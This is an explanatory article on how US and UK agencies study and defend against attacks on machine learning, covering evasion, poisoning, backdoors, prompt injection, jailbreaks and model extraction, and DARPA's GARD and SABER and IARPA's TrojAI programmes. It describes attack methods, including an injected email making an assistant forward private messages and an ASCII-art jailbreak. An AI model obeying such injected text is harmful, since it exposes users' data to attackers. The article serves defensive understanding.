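# Government and National Security Involvement in Defending Machine Learning Systems Against Adversarial Attacks

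## Attacks on machine learning and the agencies that deal with them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. A machine learning model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Instead of a person writing the model's rules by hand, a training program adjusts the weights until the model gives mostly right answers on a large set of examples. An attacker can exploit what the model learned in training to make it make mistakes, leak information or follow instructions from the wrong person. Attackers can often do this with the kind of input any user could supply, without breaking into the system.

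Governments care about attacks on machine learning because their armed forces and intelligence agencies use such models, their opponents do too, and some commercial models have abilities that officials want to keep from criminals and hostile states. Agencies therefore fund research, publish security advice, test companies' models, and study how to use the same attacks against opponents. Most of the public evidence about this work comes from the United States and Britain.

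### The attacks

The usual terms for attacks on machine learning come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, what the attacker wants to break, and how much of the system the attacker can see and control. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. One of its six authors works at the UK AI Security Institute, so the terms have some standing in both the US and the UK.

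In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use, not the model itself, so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier misidentify signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let later malicious messages through. Large modern models may be easier targets in one respect, since their developers collect text and images from all over the internet. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and change their content.

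A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. BadNets, the first published case, added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, so that the classifier put any image with the patch into a chosen class. Crude poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which its owner can notice, but a model with a trojan can behave normally when the trigger is absent. Attackers can plant a trojan through the training data, by editing the weights directly, or by offering a doctored model for others to build on.

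Language models, the kind behind chatbots, brought a further problem. They receive data and instructions through a single channel, as one stretch of text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf: an email might contain text that makes an automated assistant forward the user's private messages to the attacker. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also count cases in which users themselves override a system's instructions.)

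In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the developer trained or filtered the model to refuse. Researchers did this by drawing a forbidden word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot then gave information that it withheld when the word appeared in plain English. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction as recovering a model's structure and weights by querying it, and they cite a result that an exact copy is impossible. Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models and worked out from the answers the width of the networks and one layer of their weights. A rival developer seldom needs an exact copy, because it can collect a model's answers and use them to train another model to do the same job. This is called malicious distillation when the first developer has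 not given permission.

### How a small change flips an answer

Evasion is the easiest of these to follow in numbers. Take the simplest sort of image recogniser, a linear classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are the brightness values of the pixels, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "vehicle" and a negative score means "no vehicle".

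Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The picture scores +3, so the answer is "vehicle". The attacker then changes every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range and too little for most people to see, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5. The score is now −2, so the answer changes to "no vehicle".

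Random changes of the same size would hardly matter. About half would push the score up and half down, and the typical net shift would be 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved. This is why a model can do well on grainy pictures and still fail on ones that look clean. Large inputs also make a model more vulnerable, because the worst-case shift is the size of the change multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum grows as inputs are added unless the weights shrink to match.

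Researchers demonstrated attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups showed that nearly the same method works on neural networks, which are not linear. The attacker computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change for a tiny change in each pixel, and uses it in place of a linear model's weights. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, keeping the image within the permitted amount of change after each one.

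All of this assumes that the attacker can see inside the model. An attacker who can't may be able to submit altered images and watch how the answers change, and recent methods usually succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An army is unlikely to get that many queries to an enemy's targeting system, but it can train a substitute model on the same kind of images, develop the attack on that model, and hope that it also works on the real one. The ability of an attack to carry over from one model to another is called transferability.

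The same arithmetic shows that the attacker does not need an exact copy of the target, only a substitute with roughly similar weights. Suppose the enemy's classifier also has weights of size 0.05 and also scores the picture at +3, but its weights have the same sign as the substitute's on only 90% of the pixels. The attack lowers the score by 4.5 on those 9,000 pixels and raises it by 0.5 on the other 1,000. The net drop of 4 leaves a score of −1, so the answer still flips. At 80% agreement the score drops to exactly zero, and below 80% the attack fails.

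Real models do seem to learn similar things. Vassilev and colleagues report several studies in which separately trained networks drew similar boundaries between classes, and others in which a single pattern, added to most images, fooled networks of different designs. How well an attack transfers depends partly on how inherently fragile the target is and how complex the substitute is. Jailbreaks can also transfer, so an attacker can develop one on a model with publicly downloadable weights and then try it on a closed commercial model.

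Evidence from actual attackers gives defence ministries less cause for alarm than the mathematics of adversarial attacks does. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Physical attacks must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light. However, these attackers were fraudsters seeking money, and their crude methods are little guide to what a state could do, because a well-funded military laboratory would have more patience and better tools.

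### Why there is often no patch

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the faulty lines and releasing the new code. The linear classifier above has no faulty line to correct, because its errors come from the same weights that give the right answer on ordinary pictures. One explanation Vassilev and colleagues offer is that models rely on features that help with prediction but do not match anything people perceive.

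The owner generally has to retrain the model to remove the weakness. The best-established method is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked examples during training and train the model on them with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Many defences that need less computation have been broken. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences. Widely used AI algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those cryptographers can give for a cipher under stated conditions.

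Randomised smoothing, which takes a model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, gives a guarantee against changes up to a certain size, but only for some inputs. Engineers can formally verify small networks but not, so far, today's large models. Prompt injection most closely resembles SQL injection, a decades-old software flaw in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Language models have no separate channel for commands, so for now it is sensible to assume that an attacker will sometimes get control of the model and to limit what the model can reach.

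Outsiders can often audit open-source code for vulnerabilities, but they may not be able to inspect a model's weights for trojans in the same way. Researchers have found backdoors that persisted after users retrained a model for their own purposes, and after developers gave it additional safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues described trojans that are undetectable in principle, though Vassilev and colleagues treat whether such trojans are practical as an open question.

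Rival states can share an ordinary software bug when both run the same software. Their machine learning models can fail on the same inputs even if the states have never shared code, because engineers on both sides trained them on similar data for a similar purpose. An agency that learns how to defeat an opponent's image recogniser may therefore have learned how to defeat its own. If it publishes a defence, the opponent can use that too.

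Counter-AI is the general term for techniques to learn about, manipulate or disable an opponent's AI system. It does not mean using AI as a weapon. The term includes more than the attacks described above, since an ordinary cyberattack on the computers that run a model would also disable the model.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) defines AI security on its web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing, evasion and prompt injection make it do the wrong thing, and extraction makes it reveal the wrong thing. Counter-AI is largely an attempt to cause the same three failures in someone else's system, so defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge.

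### The agencies

That overlap matters most at signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications and usually also protect their own state's systems. In the United States, the NSA does both. Its security centre for AI issues advice and warnings, concentrating on defence companies and on national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military command, cryptology or weapons. The NSA's British counterpart is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), whose public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and citizens.

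Research funders work further from operations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for speculative research on behalf of the US military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. Both set a problem, invite proposals and give most of the work to universities and companies. Even people in government confuse the two. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, credit TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden backdoors in models, to DARPA and NIST, although it belongs to IARPA.

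Military AI offices buy and deploy systems, so they stand to inherit any flaws in them. The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in December 2021. The office supports the Maven Smart System, software that helps military staff find targets in sensor data.

Civilian test institutes examine commercial models. The American one, part of NIST, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same afterwards: evaluating models, agreeing voluntary standards with industry and serving as the government's point of contact for developers. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds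 that its remit included looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems and working with the intelligence agencies.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, receives. CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports.

The second change of name was part of a wider change in federal terminology. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.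 Statutes keep the old wording, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

The order renames AI "super intelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters meet this definition. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. The new office names do not refer to AI of that kind. The definition could still change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for Congress.

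Three of the bodies above have new names as a result. The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War, a change it announced on November 13, 2026. Its existing programmes and solicitations continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

| Parent body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) |
| Pentagon | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Department of War Super Intelligence Office (SIO) |
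| NIST, Commerce Department | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Most of the public record predates the order and uses the old names. Anyone searching official documents from late 2026 onwards will need both the old and new names.

### What outsiders can learn about secret work

Much of what these agencies do is classified, so outsiders have to piece it together from statutes, orders, calls for bids, published guidance, speeches, developers' reports, and leaks.

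Laws and executive orders are the firmest of these sources, but they show only what an agency may do, and sometimes what it must do, not how often or how well it does it. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for developers of the most capable models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to judge whether a new model belongs in that class. The questions and pass mark are not public, and the order is not evidence that the NSA has tested anything yet.

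CAISI's 2025 remit was to lead *unclassified* evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. This wording suggests that someone else was meant to lead classified ones, though the remit does not establish who, or whether they had started.

Solicitations, the notices in which agencies invite bids, are often more specific, because bidders have to know what to build. The US Navy, for example, has asked for concepts for using AI to lay out the systems inside its planned SSN(X) attack submarine. Such a notice shows what a service wants and roughly when it began looking for it, but not whether anyone delivered the product, whether it worked or whether it reached the field. An agency may also put a sensitive programme's real requirements in a classified annex, or not advertise the programme at all.

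Published guidance is good evidence of what an agency thinks defenders ought to know, but officials can leave out any technique they hope to use themselves. An attack may be missing from the guidance because the agency is unaware of it, thinks it unimportant, or is keeping it for its own use. The NSA's web page describes bringing "a hacker mindset to defense" and intervening pre-emptively. This might refer to operations against foreign attackers or just to early warnings for companies, and the rest of the page does not make clear which.

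Speeches and press statements call for more skepticism, because officials use them to impress allies, opponents and whoever sets the budget. When the Pentagon announced a new name, logo and website for its AI office, Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, spoke of ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain". Speeches are still useful for dating a policy or finding when an official first admitted to a kind of work.

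Companies publish system cards alongside new models to describe how they tested them. Sometimes a card names a government institute that took part and summarises a finding, making it one of the few sources of information on tests that the institute has not written up itself. However, the company decides what to include, and readers cannot tell from the card which of the institute's findings, if any, it left out, or what an intelligence agency may have found in a classified test.

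Leaks give the closest view of what happens inside an agency, but they are the hardest sources to check. Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is plausible, but no public document supports it. A leaked document would be stronger in that respect, but it might describe a plan that never went ahead, and the leaker would have chosen which pages to release.

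The public record also makes governments look more defensive than they are, though it is hard to say by how much. Agencies have good reason to publicize defensive work, since advice helps only if people read it, and to hide offensive work, since an opponent who hears of an attack can prepare for it.

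## DARPA's research on deceptive inputs

DARPA's main attempt to defend models against evasion was a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Hava Siegelmann, its first manager, described its aims in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

When DARPA issued its call for bids, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), researchers usually designed a defence against one known attack, and other attacks then got past it. The call described the field as increasingly pessimistic about whether defenders could keep up. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that would hold against whole classes of attack, and it refused to fund work on defences against a single attack.

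### What GARD asked for

DARPA split the work between three kinds of team. Theory teams studied what makes a model vulnerable, how to measure robustness and how much computation a defence needs. Defence teams built and tested the defences. An evaluation team built the testbed, and DARPA barred the theory and defence teams from this job so that no team would evaluate its own work. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, a later manager of GARD, counted about 15 partners, with universities doing most of the work on algorithms.

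Every defence team had to protect models that handle still images, plus either sound or video. The tests were to include attackers who knew all of a model's weights, attackers who could only submit inputs and see the answers, and attackers who had neither kind of access and had to rely on attacks transferring from other models. At least one test in each phase had to involve physical objects, such as stickers on a sign. Teams could also work on poisoning, although IARPA's TrojAI programme was mainly responsible for hidden backdoors. The first phase dealt with single sensors, the second with several sensors of the same kind, and the third with mixtures such as sound and video.

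DARPA classed GARD as basic research and excluded military systems and military data. It also limited the programme to published attacks.

The solicitation has two main measures of success. Both compare a model's accuracy under four conditions:

- N: no attack and no defence
- P: under attack, with no defence
- B: under attack, with an existing defence
- M: under attack, with the new defence

The first measure is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, (M − P)/(N − P). The second compares the new defence with the existing one, (M − P)/(B − P). Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% (N) to 10% (P), an existing defence raises it to 35% (B), and a new one raises it to 86% (M). The new defence has recovered 76 of the 80 lost points, or 0.95, which is about three times as many points as the existing defence recovered. These results would have just met DARPA's final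 target for images.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: share recovered / gain over existing defence | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video: share recovered / gain over existing defence | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The target of a hundredfold gain for sound and video can be met only if the existing defence recovers 1% or less of the lost accuracy, since no defence can be expected to recover more than all of it. DARPA evidently thought that defences for sound and video were close to useless in 2019. It does not appear to have published any scores against these targets, so outsiders can't tell how near the teams came.

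### How to test a defence

Testing starts with Armory, a software testbed that came out of GARD. A researcher loads a defended model into Armory and picks a scenario, which fixes the task, the data, and what the attacker knows and may change. One of the available datasets, APRICOT, is for testing whether object detectors can withstand adversarial patches in real scenes.

Armory then attacks the model using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started before GARD. The threats it covers include evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data (IBM Research, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*). Armory measures how far accuracy falls, and the researcher can change the scenario and run the test again. This is useful because many defences fail when the attack changes only slightly, as DARPA (2021) noted when it released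 the tools.

In the last step, someone who knows how the defence works attacks it again. This is called an *adaptive attack*. Under the standard definition, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker designs the attack after seeing the complete defence and is restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker's powers.

GARD's solicitation provided for attackers with full access to a model's weights, but not for a separate round in which someone invents a new attack for each defence. It also told research teams not to develop novel attacks. Running a published attack with full access is a weaker test than designing one for the target. To help address this, Google researchers in the programme released a set of practice defences they knew to be broken, so that other teams could learn to find the faults.

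The linear classifier in the previous section shows how much an adaptive attack can matter. Its owner might add a defence that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. An attack program that estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to each pixel will then almost always detect no change in the score, because the rounding removes those changes. The program has no direction to follow, so the defence seems to work perfectly.

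An attacker who knows about the rounding can use the weights to work out which way to shift each pixel, then shift them all by 0.01 as before. If brightness values are evenly spread, about one pixel in ten will cross a rounding boundary and change by 0.1. The score drops by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, the same as without the defence. The rounding hid the gradient from the attack program but did not make the model safer.

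This fault was common in published work. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients found it in seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Adaptive attacks got past all seven, at least in part.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke the thirteen defences mentioned in the previous section. This result is more worrying than the 2018 one because the designers of these defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves and still missed the weaknesses. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and someone has to tune them to each defence.

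If that is right, Armory's results are more informative when a defence fails. A defence that fails against ART's attacks is clearly weak, but one that passes has only withstood the attacks in that library, and a state with a good laboratory could design a new attack.

Even the way testers combine results can make a defence look stronger than it is. Two attacks might each fool a model on a different half of the test pictures. The model appears 50% robust against either attack alone, but an attacker who can choose between them will succeed every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each picture by the most damaging attack on it.

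Researchers working on language models have been slow to apply these lessons. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini model, notes that many academic tests of prompt injection defences still used attackers who did not adapt. Its own experiments used attacks tailored to each defence.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up best under adaptive attack, and GARD's solicitation gave a version of it as an example of the existing defence that new ones had to beat. It treats training as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

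min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The attacker changes the picture by δ, and ε is the largest change allowed. L is the loss, which rises as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training examples. Inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. The defender then adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible on average.

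This method has the advantage of not depending on how the attacker finds δ, because a model that can withstand the worst change within the limit can withstand all of them. For a linear classifier, the attack in the previous section finds the worst change exactly. For a neural network, developers have to approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent. They therefore have no proof that they have found the worst change, and a better attacker might find one that the training missed.

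Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because the developer has to attack the model throughout. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, the computer calculates ten gradients for the attack and one for the weight update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. That may be acceptable for a small image recogniser in a drone, but it is a serious obstacle for a developer whose ordinary training run is already very expensive.

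Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. In the linear example, 10,000 weights of size 0.05 allowed the attacker to lower the score by 5. If adversarial training sets 9,000 of those weights to zero and keeps the other 1,000, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.5. If the remaining pixels contributed 1 point of the picture's original score of 3, the score under attack is still at least 0.5 and the model still answers "vehicle". But the 9,000 discarded pixels had supplied the other 2 points, which the model might have needed to recognise a vehicle in a hazier picture.

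The protection is also limited to the kind of change used in training. A model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. DARPA officials pointed out this limitation in 2019.

Defences still have these problems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, reports that adversarial training still scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and fails to carry over from one type of attack to another. Randomised smoothing provides guarantees, but they usually don't cover every change too small for people to notice. The paper concludes that, for the systems now in use that handle both text and images, no defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models.

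GARD aimed in 2019 for a general defence, and by this account nobody has one. Draper seems to have accepted a more modest goal while the programme was still running. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not expect any defence to be "perfect forever", and he hoped that developers would use ART to download new defences as researchers produced them, much as people update antivirus software. But retraining a model takes far longer than installing an antivirus update.

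### The handover to the Pentagon's AI office

GARD ended in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was finishing. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said at a public event that "some of those tools and capabilities" had gone to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. He did not specify which ones, but he said the office could adapt them to military needs, which suggests that they weren't yet ready for military use.

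The 2024 handover may have led to HEART, a military version of ART that IBM made with the AI office's testing programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, HEART is designed around Pentagon needs such as drones and surveillance. Its documentation describes it as a selection of ART's tools that works with the rest of JATIC's software. The connection with GARD is plausible, but ART was IBM's project before DARPA helped pay for it, and IBM could have made HEART without the handover.

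Public evidence indicates that GARD's tools reached the Pentagon's testers, but there is no documented case of them reaching troops. HEART is for testing models before anyone relies on them, so it would not be evidence that a drone or targeting system carries a GARD defence. Turek spoke of providing tools to an office, and neither he nor the HEART documents name a fielded system that uses them. In IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial*, an analyst finds HEART while researching how to protect a model, but she is fictional.

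### SABER: testing attacks in the field

In March 2025, DARPA invited bids for a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). SABER is paying for a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions and measure the damage. The targets are systems that the US military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the risks that attacks pose to such systems in operation "remain largely unknown".

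Laboratory research doesn't show how well attacks would work on the battlefield, because it makes the attacker's job too easy. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) criticizes most research for giving the attacker the model's weights and complete control over its input. A real enemy would have to obtain the weights or attack without them. An adversarial patch lying in a field would also have to work in glare and bad weather, and after the camera had processed the image. DARPA therefore treated laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can do, and wanted to know how close to that limit a real attacker could get.

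That might be too optimistic, because an enemy doesn't have to attack only the model's input. In slides for bidders, Bastian (2025), the army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, marked eight places where an attacker could interfere with a military AI system. The attacker could:

- alter the environment in which the military collects its training data
- manipulate the sensors
- corrupt the link between the sensors and the data store
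- break into the data store
- tamper with the model itself
- degrade the data reaching the model in use
- probe the model to extract information
- place a patch or backdoor trigger in view

Bastian added that nobody had yet combined physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare into one such attack. A combined attack could do more harm than one would expect from laboratory studies of the model alone.

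SABER's red team may use all four methods, as long as the attack works through the AI. It may hack into a vehicle to steal the model's weights and use them to design a better patch, but it may not take over the steering directly. In one example from the solicitation, an intruder poisons the data used to retrain a vehicle's vision model. The vehicle would still perform well at the test range and fail only in a particular kind of terrain, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem.

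Outside contractors develop the attacks, and one of them will combine their tools into a single kit. A government team uses the kit against vehicles supplied by other research teams. The government team starts without passwords, model weights or backdoors, but DARPA plans to vary its level of access to see what difference that makes.

Each of the two exercises lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser), so fooling one camera may not be enough. In the second, the red team tries to make drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Both exercises exclude generative models such as chatbots.

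DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of making and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each item matters. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment, and DARPA wants the team's effectiveness to be 10%, 20% and then 40% higher in the next three.

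The red team could reach the final target without doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal, and the first attack slows the vehicle to 90% of its normal speed, with time and cost both at 0.6. The average is 0.7 and the effectiveness is 1.43. If the team halves the time and cost, the average falls to 0.5 and the effectiveness rises 40% to 2, but the vehicle's speed stays at 90% of normal. The overall score alone therefore doesn't show how vulnerable the vehicle is, although a cheap, quick attack is certainly more useful to an enemy than a slow, expensive one.

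DARPA told bidders to expect SABER to start in early November 2025, but the earliest awards on public record date from February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to a notice republished by SAM Daily (2026), and Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to the contract database BidPulsar. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work on physical attacks. If DARPA counts SABER's 24 months from February, the ground vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise ends in November 2027. Neither DARPA nor these contractors appear to have published any results.

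### What SABER suggests about GARD

GARD and SABER address different questions, and DARPA has not described SABER as a response to any failure of GARD. GARD excluded military systems, so meeting every one of its targets would not have shown DARPA how a drone would fare on a battlefield. Unlike GARD, SABER does not seek a defence. In DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), officials told a bidder that the programme "is not interested in defense", though the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' suppliers.

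Bastian told bidders in his slides that no adequate tools existed for military red teams to test AI systems in operation. The image credits on that slide include the documentation for ART, GARD's main toolkit, so he evidently knew about it and thought it insufficient for this job. That judgement is fair. ART can calculate a harmful change to an input, but someone still has to print the patch, get it in front of the camera and make it work from a moving vehicle.

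GARD appears to have done more for testing than for defence. The Pentagon has a version of ART, and other researchers can use Armory and the datasets for free. But there are no public scores for GARD's defences, no sign that they are in use, and no general defence in the wider literature two years after the programme ended.

SABER's first experiment, with existing tools, could show how much of that laboratory work applies to real vehicles. Unlike GARD's open research, SABER's work goes up to the SECRET level and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the findings may not become public.

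## IARPA's search for hidden backdoors

DARPA worked mainly on evasion, while IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, worked on trojans. IARPA announced its programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The first aim was software that could estimate the probability that a trained model contained a trojan. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing trojans. The last test rounds date from late 2024.

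*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the tests and their results. The contractors who built the detectors helped write it, and each team described its own methods. NIST ran the official tests, so the leaderboard scores are more trustworthy than figures from a team's own experiments.

### Why IARPA chose finished models

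Controlling a model's training is the surest way to keep trojans out, but an intelligence agency often can't do that. It may buy the model from a vendor, download it from a public repository, or adapt a large model that someone else trained. In each case the agency gets the weights but sees little or none of the training data. IARPA therefore wanted a check that engineers could run on a completed system before deploying it, according to its leaflet *TrojAI* (2024).

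Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger probably won't try it. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Because the patch is an ordinary object, enemy soldiers could choose to wear it only when they wanted the model to misclassify them.

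IARPA did little work on finding poisoned examples in a dataset, because IARPA's users seldom have the dataset. It also mostly left out trojans built into a model's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design.

The threat remains largely hypothetical. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. That result is only weak evidence, because the detectors often fail on models unlike those their designers worked with. The malicious models that researchers have found in repositories mostly carried ordinary harmful code that runs on the user's computer.

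### The contest

Researchers can't measure how well a detector works without models that they know do or don't contain trojans, and no stock of real trojaned models was available. The evaluators, led by NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, therefore made 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged in size from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

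The early rounds used traffic signs. The evaluators pasted a sign onto a street scene and planted trojans by the BadNets method, with a coloured polygon as the patch. Majurski, Juba and colleagues explain in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* that a few extra training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled as speed limit signs, can be enough to plant a trojan. The evaluators also put polygons on other signs without changing the labels, so that the model would learn to misread one particular sign rather than react to any polygon.

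Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only in one colour or one part of the picture, and others were a colour filter over the whole image. In a model that located animals in photographs, a patch on a zebra hid that zebra but not the others. The evaluators also trained a simulated vehicle to reach a target and avoid an obstacle. When bystanders flanked or tailed the vehicle, it headed for the obstacle instead.

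For each detection round, the evaluators published a training set of labelled models and normally withheld two others, the test and holdout sets. Teams packaged their detectors as software containers and could submit one roughly every 12 hours. NIST ran each container on a machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. The teams never saw the test models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand.

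A team could still have tuned its detector to the test set by submitting repeatedly and keeping whatever raised its score. NIST checked for this in the image round of February 2021. Detectors often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. Repeated submissions therefore don't seem to have inflated the leaderboard scores, at least in that round.

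NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. If a model is clean, a detector that puts the probability of a trojan at 0.9 scores 2.3, and one that puts it at 0.999 scores 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making the detectors any better at distinguishing clean models from trojaned ones.

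NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. But the AUC doesn't show users of the detector what score should separate the models they accept from the ones they reject.

The evaluators also gave teams fewer training models over time. The first round included 1,000, and the first language model round included 12. In some rounds, teams got only one clean model and one trojaned model.

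### Weight analysis

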